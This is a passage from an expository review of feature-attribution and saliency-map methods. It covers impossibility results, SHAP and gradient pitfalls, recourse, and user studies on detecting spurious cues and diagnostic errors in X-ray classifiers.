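An example with one feature at x = 3 and a baseline of 0 illustrates the proof. Suppose models A and B both score 10 at x = 3. Between x = 2 and x = 4, A's score rises by 1 per unit and B's falls by 1 per unit. Outside this range, both scores can vary in any way, so they can take any value at x = 0.

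The contribution is 2 in both models if both scores at 0 are 8, −5 if both are 15, and zero if both are 10. Any contribution is therefore compatible with a score that rises, falls or stays flat between 2 and 4, so we cannot infer from the contribution alone whether the model relies on the feature locally.

A test that uses the contribution has the same input for A and B, so it answers "raises" with the same probability q for both. It is right about A with probability q and about B with probability 1 − q. Its sensitivity can't exceed q and its specificity can't exceed 1 − q, so their sum can't exceed 1. For more features, the proof uses a sum of bent functions, one for each feature. By linearity, each feature's number can then be set separately.

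A map can mislead even when the model is fixed, because the user doesn't know whether the model behaves like A or B. This argument doesn't depend on retraining, unlike the theorem of Caraker and colleagues about rankings that change between equally good models.

### Why slopes do better for small changes

The theorem doesn't apply to the gradient because the gradient isn't complete. Changing a model far from the input doesn't change its slope at the input, and a positive slope for a feature guarantees that a small enough increase in that feature raises the score.

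How small an increase must be to guarantee a higher score depends on how quickly the slope can change. If the slope is s and changes by at most β per unit, raising the feature by t raises the score by at least st − βt²/2, which is positive when t is between 0 and 2s/β. For the field with one unit of fertiliser, s and β are both 2, so any increase of less than 2 units raises the score. An increase of exactly 2 units leaves the score unchanged, and a larger one lowers it.

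A fine ripple in the score leaves almost no range over which the slope is guaranteed to predict how the score changes. For example, f(x) = x + 0.01·sin(1000x) has a slope of −9 at some points, although raising x by 0.1 always raises the score by at least 0.08.

The slope can be zero even when the model uses the feature. For example, it is zero at 2 units of fertiliser, where the yield is at its peak.

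Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, argue that in general no map can both follow the local slopes and add up to the score. A ReLU network is linear within each of many regions, so its slopes are constant within a region, and Srinivas and Fleuret require the map to be constant there too. But contributions that add up to the score difference have to change whenever the score changes, even within a region.

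The conflict appears in a function that equals x₁ + 3x₂ when both inputs are at most 1, and 3x₁ + x₂ when both are above 1. The table gives integrated gradients from a zero baseline for three points where both inputs are above 1.

| Input | Slopes | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | 3 and 1 | 2.5 and 3.5 |
| (2, 2) | 3 and 1 | 4 and 4 |
| (4, 4) | 3 and 1 | 10 and 6 |

A small change in x₁ has three times the effect of the same change in x₂ at all three points. But when the features are ranked by contribution, x₂ comes first in the top row, the two tie in the middle row, and x₁ comes first in the bottom row. The ranking still reflects the lower region, where x₂ has the steeper slope.

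Srinivas and Fleuret solve this by crediting the network's biases as well as its inputs. In a ReLU network, the score is exactly the sum of every input and every bias, each multiplied by its slope. This keeps both properties, but it produces many more numbers than there are pixels. To draw them as one picture, Srinivas and Fleuret take absolute values and rescale them, so the picture no longer adds up to the score.

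### Are trained models this badly behaved?

The theorem rules out a guarantee that a test will be right for every model. It doesn't establish how often people will be misled in practice, and one could object that nobody trains a network to bend in just the way that makes a test fail. The theorem allows for a test that gives the right answer for 99% of realistic models, as long as it fails on some of the others.

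The problem also occurs with ordinary curves, not only with carefully constructed functions. For f(x) = ax + bx² at x = 1, with half the baseline points at −1 and half at 1, the average baseline score is b. The contribution is therefore a + b − b = a, while the slope is a + 2b. The contribution and the slope have opposite signs whenever b has the opposite sign to a and is more than half as large in magnitude. If a and b are independent and uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, this happens in 37.5% of cases. Other kinds of curve would give other figures, and nobody knows which kind best represents trained networks.

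Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether people could use attributions from trained networks to find changes that would improve the output, and to tell whether a network relied on a feature. Methods that describe the model's behaviour close to the input sometimes did well on the tabular data, but every method performed close to chance on the images.

These results are good evidence that the theorem describes a practical problem, but they don't cover the way people usually read heat maps. The networks were small, and in the image tests each feature was a single pixel. Changing one pixel seldom changes an image classifier's output much, and most users look at whole regions. A map could be useless for predicting the effect of one pixel and still mark the right part of a photograph.

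### How simple the model has to be

The model in the theorem can bend away from the input, so limiting how much it bends should make contributions more useful. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) prove a result of this kind in *Feature Attribution from First Principles* for methods that are complete and linear, assign zero to unused features, and change only a limited amount when the model changes slightly. For a smooth model, the contributions equal the gradient multiplied by the input's difference from the baseline, plus an error of at most L·d·M/2, where d is the number of features, M is the model's greatest curvature, and L measures how strongly the method responds to a change in the model.

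If the model is linear, M is zero and the contributions of features above their baselines have the signs a user would expect. But the error bound grows with the number of features, so for a photograph with 150,528 inputs it can be very loose even when the curvature is slight.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau blame the axioms as too restrictive and propose keeping only linearity. They build contributions from simple functions that equal 1 inside a box and 0 outside it. With two features scaled from 0 to 1, one version of their method gives the first feature the model's average score over all values of the second. This avoids some contradictions between axioms, but it doesn't restore the inference about direction, because with a single feature the contribution is the score itself, which would again be 3 for both 1 and 3 units of fertiliser.

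In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) ask what an explanation allows a user of a tabular model to rule out. The user knows something about the kind of model and knows its prediction for one row. An explanation eliminates the models that would have produced a different explanation. It counts as informative if, for some random samples of other rows, the remaining models can produce fewer patterns of predictions than were possible before the explanation.

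By this definition, a gradient is uninformative if the user knows only that the model is differentiable and that its slopes have a known size limit. The model could always have a tiny wiggle around the explained row that gives the gradient any permitted value without changing the outputs for the sampled rows. The gradient becomes informative once the user also knows a limit on how quickly the slopes change, which is the β in the fertiliser calculation.

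SHAP with independent sampling is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth. Apart from the overall average, the SHAP values for a row depend only on the model's output for rows that share at least one value with it. Two real rows almost never share an exact value in columns of continuous measurements. A deep enough tree can therefore place each of the other rows in its own tiny leaf and give it any prediction without changing the SHAP values. Explaining any finite number of rows doesn't solve this problem.

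SHAP is informative if the user knows that the tree has at most K levels. The proof requires more points than the tree can have leaves, which means more than 2^K points, or about a thousand for a tree with ten levels. But a boosted model with 1,000 such trees can need up to 10,000 levels when written as a single tree, so the guarantee has little practical value for such a model.

This work applies a strict standard of evidence, counting only what a user can rule out with certainty. Günther and colleagues accept that uninformative explanations can still be useful hints for finding bugs, and they stress that an informative explanation may convey very little. Their results suggest that a lender or hospital should report how smooth or how deep the model is alongside the contributions, since the contributions alone support no firm conclusion.

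### When a column gets zero in every row

Dropping a column can be a mistake even if its contribution is zero, or close to it, in every row. In *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) constructed a model on ring-shaped data in which one feature's SHAP value was zero at every data point, although the output clearly depended on that feature.

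A small table can produce the same effect. Column a has four values and column b has two. The table gives the model's score for all eight combinations, but only the four in bold occur in the data, each equally often.

| | a = 0 | a = 1 | a = 2 | a = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b = 0 | **1** | **−1** | −3 | 3 |
| b = 1 | −3 | 3 | **1** | **−1** |

In the four real rows, *a* alone determines the score, which is 1 when *a* is even and −1 when it is odd. But with independent sampling, *a*'s Shapley value is zero in all four rows and *b*'s equals the whole score.

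For the row a = 0, b = 0, knowing only a gives an average score of (1 − 3)/2 = −1. The overall average is 0, so adding a first lowers the score by 1. Knowing only b gives an average of 0, and adding a then raises the score to 1. The two effects of a cancel because the averages include combinations that never occur.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that a column is safe to drop if its SHAP value is zero for every combination of values the columns can each take, including combinations that never occur. To check this, an analyst shuffles each column independently, then computes the SHAP values and averages their absolute values. In the example, shuffling makes all eight combinations equally likely, and a's average rises from 0 to 1. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also prove a similar guarantee for averages that are small but not zero, and another for KernelSHAP. The check is conservative because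 it also keeps columns that affect the model only in rows that never occur.

*Explainable AI needs formalization* points out that gradients, LRP, LIME, integrated gradients and Shapley values all give non-zero scores to features that have no statistical connection with the outcome, such as a column that the model uses only to cancel noise in another. These scores are right about the model, but they would mislead someone looking for causes or symptoms of an illness.

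### Recourse

A person denied a loan by a model may want to know what to change to get a different decision. Researchers call this recourse. United States law requires lenders to give rejected applicants the principal reasons, and companies often use the features with the largest SHAP or LIME values as these reasons.

Shapley values can give a rejected person what *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Friedler and Ustun, 2024) calls "reasons without recourse", which are reasons the person cannot act on to get approved. In one of the paper's examples, a model approves only people who are under 60 and have savings of at least $60,000. If approval counts as 1, the average prediction is 0.25, because 40 of the 160 people in the table meet both conditions. For a 65-year-old with less than $60,000, the prediction is 0, and age and savings each get a Shapley value of −0.125. A letter that named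 low savings as a principal reason for the rejection would encourage this person to save more, although the model rejects everyone aged 60 or over.

They found a similar case with an XGBoost model trained on credit data. The four features with the largest SHAP values for one rejected applicant included age, which nobody can change, and credit utilisation, which wouldn't have changed the decision at any permitted value. Changing monthly income or the number of credit lines could have changed the decision, but neither was among the four.

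Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) prove in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* that, for some continuous models, no attribution method can meet two requirements at once. The first is that whenever a change within a person's reach would achieve their goal, the attribution points towards such a change. The second is that the attribution is continuous, so that nearly identical people don't get very different advice.

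Suppose a person needs to raise the score f(x) = x² by 1 and can change x by at most 2. Increasing x works if x is at least −0.75, because (x + 2)² − x² = 4x + 4, and decreasing x works if x is at most 0.75. For the sign of the attribution to show a direction that works, it must be negative below −0.75 and positive above 0.75. A continuous attribution must therefore be zero somewhere in between, where it gives no direction even though both directions work.

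In one example, a program accepted a profile picture only if the person and the background differed enough in brightness. For one rejected picture, all the methods produced flat maps, although darkening the background would have made the picture acceptable. The gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients maps were zero everywhere. A version of LIME with one region for the person and another for the background gave every pixel the same large positive value, even though brightening every pixel equally wouldn't have changed the contrast.

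Fokkema and colleagues suggest listing several possible changes instead of a single direction. If a model accepts every point between any two inputs it accepts, pointing to the nearest accepted input provides both recourse and steady advice, but few useful models are that simple. When the two requirements conflict, they prioritize recourse, which seems right because steady advice doesn't help if it doesn't work.

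### Querying the model directly

If a user can say which change matters, the simplest approach is to make that change and run the model. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this rather than inferring its effect from contributions.

For a single feature, the computer can try values at regular intervals. If the values are s apart and the score changes by at most L per unit, the score between two neighboring values can't exceed the higher of their two scores by more than L·s/2. With L = 10 and s = 0.01, the highest score found is at most 0.05 below the true maximum over the range searched.

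For several features at once, the computer can try random combinations within the permitted ranges. If a share p of the combinations achieves the goal, n tries all miss with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Keeping that probability below η takes about

n = ln(1/η) / p

tries. If one feature achieves the goal over 40% of its range, six tries give a better than 90% chance of finding a suitable value. If ten features each have to be in the right 40% of their ranges, p is 0.4¹⁰, or about 0.0001, and the same chance takes about 22,000 tries. That is about a fifth of what KernelSHAP needs for one row with ten columns and 100 background rows, if it tries every set of columns.

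The 40% figure assumes that the highest score isn't at the edge of the permitted range, so that values on both sides of it succeed. If it is in a corner, half of the successful range can be cut off for each feature, which divides p by 2¹⁰ and requires about 1,000 times as many tries. The number of tries also grows exponentially with the number of features, so this kind of search is impractical for individual pixels. For a photograph, a user would have to choose a few regions and a few ways of altering them.

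Cheon and colleagues query the model directly and score each feature by the share of its permitted changes that lead to the desired prediction. In their example, the model has rejected a 24-year-old with three loans and no guarantor.

| Feature | Permitted changes | Changes that lead to approval | Responsiveness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of loans | 2, 1 or 0 | 2 or 0 | 2/3 |
| Guarantor | Yes | Yes | 1 |
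| Age | None | None | 0 |

A responsiveness score of zero means that no permitted change to this feature alone will reverse the decision, whereas a contribution has no such definite meaning. Changing two features together still might reverse it, so zeros for every feature don't prove that the person has no way to get approved. The scores also depend on someone listing the permitted changes correctly. A score of 2/3 doesn't show which changes succeed, and the applicant needs to know this because, in this example, paying off one loan works but paying off two doesn't.

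## What people can do with a map

A saliency map can give its reader an idea worth testing, even when the map proves nothing. Researchers have studied whether maps help people with real tasks, such as spotting a faulty model or a wrong diagnosis.

### A photographer's tag

Around 1900, a horse called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic but was watching his trainer's reactions. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues describe an image classifier that similarly relied on a cue unrelated to its task.

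One study compared two classifiers trained on PASCAL VOC, a public set of photographs in 20 classes. One was a deep network, and the other applied a linear model to Fisher vectors, an older way of summarising local patterns in an image as a list of numbers. The two were almost equally good at recognising horses, with an average precision of 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the older classifier. But their LRP maps looked very different. In one photograph, the network's map marked the horse and rider, while the older classifier's map marked a photographer's tag in the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse images had such a tag, and nobody had noticed this for almost a decade.

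The researchers confirmed the finding by editing images. When they removed the tag from a photograph of a horse, the older classifier no longer recognised the horse, but the network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a sports car, the older classifier's prediction changed from "car" to "horse".

Several things made this cue easy to find. The tag was small, so nothing else lay under the bright area of the map, and anyone could see that it wasn't part of a horse. It also kept appearing in the same part of the image. The older classifier computed separate numbers for different sections of the image, which probably made a cue with a fixed position easier to learn. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) notes that in an extreme case like this, a map of a single test image can reveal the fault.

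In the same study, the researchers at first missed a cue that the deep network used to recognise aeroplanes. To make photographs square, they had padded them by repeating the border pixels, and for aeroplanes this padding was mostly plain blue. They looked through maps for all 20 classes without noticing the cue. The padding was visible and always at the border, but it didn't look suspicious next to a blue sky. They discovered the cue only when a program grouped the maps by similarity, and they then found that changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

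### Cues that nobody suspects

The people who found the tag were experts in the method. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The participants saw photographs of dogs, the predicted breeds and saliency maps, then rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale. The table gives the median ratings for three of the models. A spurious cue is a pattern that appears with a label in the training data but has no real connection to it.

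| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relies on a spurious cue | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained with wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The paper concludes that people fail to identify defective models from maps. The ratings suggest a weaker conclusion, at least for gradient and SmoothGrad maps, where the median rating fell from 4 to 2 for the model with the spurious cue. Most participants said that this model's maps didn't highlight what they expected, although some still recommended it. They rejected the model with wrong labels mainly because of its predictions. The study compares ratings of different models but has no group that worked without maps, so it doesn't show how much the maps contributed.

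In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained networks on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs. They added a cue (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) to the training images of one class. They then added the cue to clean images from other classes, and counted a network as reliant on it if more than 85% of the network's predictions switched to the cue's class.

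They then measured the similarity of maps with SSIM, which is 1 for identical maps. These are the results for networks that estimate age from hand X-rays, with the hospital tag as the cue:

| Maps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagged image, reliant network, against an ideal map that marks only the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
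| Tagged image, normal network, against the same ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Untagged image, reliant network against normal network | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The first row shows that someone who already suspects the tag can confirm that the map marks it. But the maps of a normal network resemble the ideal map nearly as much, so a bright tag doesn't prove that the network relies on it. Some of this similarity may come from areas that are blank in both maps.

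The last row represents a user who has no tagged images to look at, so the maps can't mark the tag. For three of the methods, the two networks' maps differed considerably, but most users have only one network and can't make this comparison. Even if they noticed something odd, they wouldn't know from the map to look for a hospital tag.

The study also asked 200 people to rate dog-breed classifiers from 1 to 5, including a normal model and a faulty one that relied on a spurious cue. Some participants saw SmoothGrad maps, while a control group saw only predictions. People with maps gave the normal model a median of 4 and the faulty one a 3, whether or not they had been warned about spurious cues. The control group gave both models a 4 without the warning, but gave the normal model a 3 and the faulty one a 4 with it. The maps made people more doubtful of the faulty model, but not enough to reject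 it. The only group that rejected it, with a median of 2, had been warned and used TCAV, which measures how much a prediction depends on a concept that the user names in advance.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion and argues that some explanation methods may be able to detect unknown cues. It proposes a way to compare all types of explanation on this task. However, a good score would not show whether a person looking at the maps would notice the cue.

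### Cues without a place

In the 2022 study, every saliency method struggled to reveal that a network relied on background blur, even when the researchers knew what to look for. The methods struggled because a map gives a number to each place, while blur is a relation between neighbouring pixels. A map might mark the whole background, but it could look the same if the network were using grass or sky instead.

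Colour tone is even harder to show. Suppose a classifier's score is the average red value of an image minus its average blue value. In an image with n pixels, the score has a slope of 1/n for each pixel's red value and −1/n for its blue value. The gradient map is therefore a uniform rectangle, although the classifier uses every pixel. Multiplying the slopes by the pixel values would highlight red objects, and a viewer might wrongly conclude that the classifier recognises them. LIME has the same difficulty with the "retro" photographs that Ribeiro and colleagues described.

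A user who suspects that a model relies on a cue in the background can test this without a map, by blurring or recolouring the whole background and running the model again.

### Learning to predict a classifier

If a map helps people understand a classifier, they should be able to predict how the classifier will label new images. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 1,150 online participants. Each person studied five images with the classifier's predictions, then guessed its predictions for seven new ones, and did this three times with different images. Participants saw the maps only while studying, so they could not infer the answers from them during the test.

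One group saw no maps. Another saw maps of eye-catching areas computed without the classifier, to check whether any heat map would make people pay more attention. There were three tasks, with about 30 people in each group:

- A classifier told huskies from wolves by the background.
- A classifier sorted leaves from two plant families that people can't separate by shape.
- A ResNet-50 often confused kit foxes with red foxes.

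For the dogs and the foxes, half the images were ones the classifier got wrong, so knowing the animals did not help people guess. The table gives the percentage of correct guesses, averaged over the three tests.

| Maps shown while studying | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6 | 75.2 | 59.9 |
| Unrelated to the classifier | 58.6 | 76.7 | 56.1 |
| Gradient | 65.6 | 84.8 | 60.0 |
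| SmoothGrad | 74.0 | 85.0 | 55.6 |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5 | 82.6 | 53.7 |

Grad-CAM raised accuracy by 21 percentage points for the huskies and wolves. This is the best evidence that maps can help ordinary people discover a bad rule. The conditions were favourable, because the snow and grass were plainly visible in the images and the classifier's many mistakes also pointed to the background. Gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients maps gave significant improvements for the leaves. None of the six methods helped for the foxes.

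Colin and colleagues attribute the failure to maps showing which areas of an image matter to a classifier but not which features it uses there. A map may mark a fox's ears, but both species have ears, and the map doesn't show which ear shape is evidence for which species. Maps were less useful when the areas they marked looked more alike in the two classes, which supports this explanation. However, the evidence comes from only three tasks, so other differences between the tasks could also explain it. Deletion scores were a poor guide to which maps helped people, and some of the methods with the best scores were among the least useful.

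### Deciding whether a prediction is right

Users more often need to decide whether to accept a particular prediction. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) asked 320 people whether a ResNet-34 had labelled images correctly. Each person judged 30 images, including correctly classified photographs, misclassified ones and adversarial images, which the researchers had altered slightly to make the network fail. Some people saw only the image, the network's label and its confidence, and others also saw one kind of explanation.

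| Explanation | Correct answers, ImageNet (%) | Correct answers, dog breeds (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| Extremal perturbation, an optimised mask | 73.9 | 56.7 |
| Heat map of the most noticeable object, made without the classifier | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Three similar training images with the predicted label | 76.1 | 57.2 |

On ImageNet, the three kinds of heat map did not differ significantly in how much they helped people, even though one was made without using the classifier. Similar training images helped more. They could show, for example, that birds in the predicted class had different colours from the bird in the photograph, while a heat map often marked the main object whether the label was right or wrong. On dog breeds, the optimised masks and the similar images both made people significantly less accurate. With adversarial images of dogs, explanations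 tended to make people agree with the network's wrong label.

Maps looked more useful when Nguyen and colleagues left out the adversarial images and weighted the others by how common they are in ImageNet. Automatically accepting labels above a confidence threshold gave 80.8% accuracy. People who saw only the confidence reached 84.8%, and people who also saw a heat map reached up to 88.8%. But people who saw the heat map made without the classifier also beat the automatic rule by at least 6 points, so much of the benefit may come from drawing attention to the object.

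Among machine-learning researchers, too, the five who saw Grad-CAM maps were right less often (68.0% of the time) than the six who saw similar images (76.7%), though these groups were very small.

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 studies with 50 people each. In one, participants saw a photograph of a bird and a Grad-CAM map for the predicted species, but were not told the species' name. They then judged whether the prediction was correct. They accepted 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the wrong ones, which Kim and colleagues attribute to confirmation bias. The study had no group without maps, because people shown only a photograph would have had nothing to judge. It therefore shows that people accept wrong predictions when they have maps, but not whether the maps made them more trusting.

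In another task, participants saw maps for four possible species and chose the correct one. They succeeded 71.2% of the time when the classifier was right. When it was wrong and they most needed help, they succeeded only 26.4% of the time, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Even so, participants in the studies would choose a model without explanations over one with them only if it was 6.2 to 10.9 percentage points more accurate.

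*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) separates the effect of a prediction from that of its explanation. Participants answered logic puzzles, then saw an AI system's answer, and finally saw an explanation. Their accuracy rose after they saw the answer but not after the explanation, while their confidence rose only after the explanation. The study used logic puzzles rather than images, so it is indirect evidence about saliency maps, but it shows why asking people how much they trust an explanation isn't enough to tell whether it helps them. The ratings that Bhusal and colleagues collected, for example, don't show whether people could tell a correct classification from a wrong one.

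Results for tables are also mixed. Nguyen and colleagues cite one study in which attributions helped people predict the risk of hypoxemia, or low blood oxygen, from medical data. In another, on house prices, attributions helped only marginally and sometimes made people's predictions worse.

### Finding disease on X-rays

Doctors might use a map to find the abnormality that led to a prediction. In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) compared maps from eight methods with the areas that experts had marked on chest X-rays. Their measure runs from 0 to 1 and is high if a map's brightest pixels cover the abnormality and little else. They also tested an "average mask", the average of all the marked areas in the training and validation images, which is the same for every patient.

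| | Collapsed lung | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Best saliency method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Average mask | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Network trained to locate the abnormality | 0.404 | 0.596 |

XRAI, which scores whole regions using integrated gradients, was the only method significantly better than the average mask. For pneumonia, the average mask beat the other seven methods. A hospital that needs to locate an abnormality would do better with a network trained for that purpose, as Arun and colleagues recommend.

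Radiologists are much better than saliency maps at locating findings, as Saporta and colleagues found in 2022. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) confirmed this for Grad-CAM. The brightest point of the map lay inside the marked area for 57.5% of 520 findings with a convolutional network and 38.1% with a vision transformer. Radiologists who marked a single point for each finding were right 88.8% of the time.

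Even close agreement with a radiologist would not show how the network reached its prediction. The average mask, which uses no network, agrees with radiologists fairly well. In Arun and colleagues' pneumonia test, SmoothGrad maps from a network with random weights matched the marked areas better than maps from the trained network did. XRAI, the best method for location, failed their randomization test on both datasets.

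A map can also mark the right place when the network uses the wrong cue. Suppose many patients with a collapsed lung already have a drainage tube in their chest. A map that marks the area around the tube may overlap with the radiologist's outline, whether the network recognises the collapsed lung or the tube. Removing the tube from the image and running the network again would help show which one it recognises.

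Comparing maps with radiologists' eye movements has the same problem, and a map could also match their gaze reasonably well just by being bright in the middle. *Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods* (2021) found that each radiologist's gaze was only slightly more similar to the other radiologists' average gaze than to a general preference for the centre of the image.

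### Catching errors at a new hospital

A map could still be useful if it looked different when the network was wrong. Chapagai and colleagues tested this with networks trained on X-rays from one American hospital and used at another in California and at two in Hanoi. The test included many errors, since between 47% and 66% of the findings the networks reported were wrong.

They measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest by dividing the chest's share of the map's total saliency by the chest's share of the image's area. If the chest fills 60% of the image and receives 90% of the saliency, the ratio is 1.5. They then calculated how often a randomly chosen correct finding had a higher ratio than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than chance. The table shows the results for Grad-CAM on the convolutional network and compares them with the network's confidence, measured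 by how far its logit was from the threshold for reporting a finding.

| X-rays from | Concentration on the chest | Network's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Original hospital | 0.484 | 0.646 |
| California | 0.487 | 0.607 |
| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 |

The maps gave no useful warning of wrong findings at the two American hospitals. In Hanoi they gave some warning, but less than the model's confidence did. Adding the maps to a detector that used confidence made it worse in Hanoi. The detector had been fitted at the original hospital, where findings with more concentrated maps were slightly more often wrong after accounting for confidence, so it treated concentrated maps as a sign of error. In Hanoi the relationship was reversed.

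People also can't use Grad-CAM as an independent check on this type of network's prediction, because its map, before negative values are removed, is the logit divided among the cells of a grid.

Software scored these maps, so the study doesn't show whether a radiologist would have noticed something useful in them. The measure is also crude, because a map that marks the wrong lung counts as concentrated on the chest. But the evidence from clinicians that these papers cite is not encouraging either. Arun and colleagues cite a study in which adding saliency maps to the model's prediction gave clinicians no further improvement. Chapagai and colleagues cite a randomized study in which explanations did not offset the harm a systematically biased model did to clinicians' decisions.
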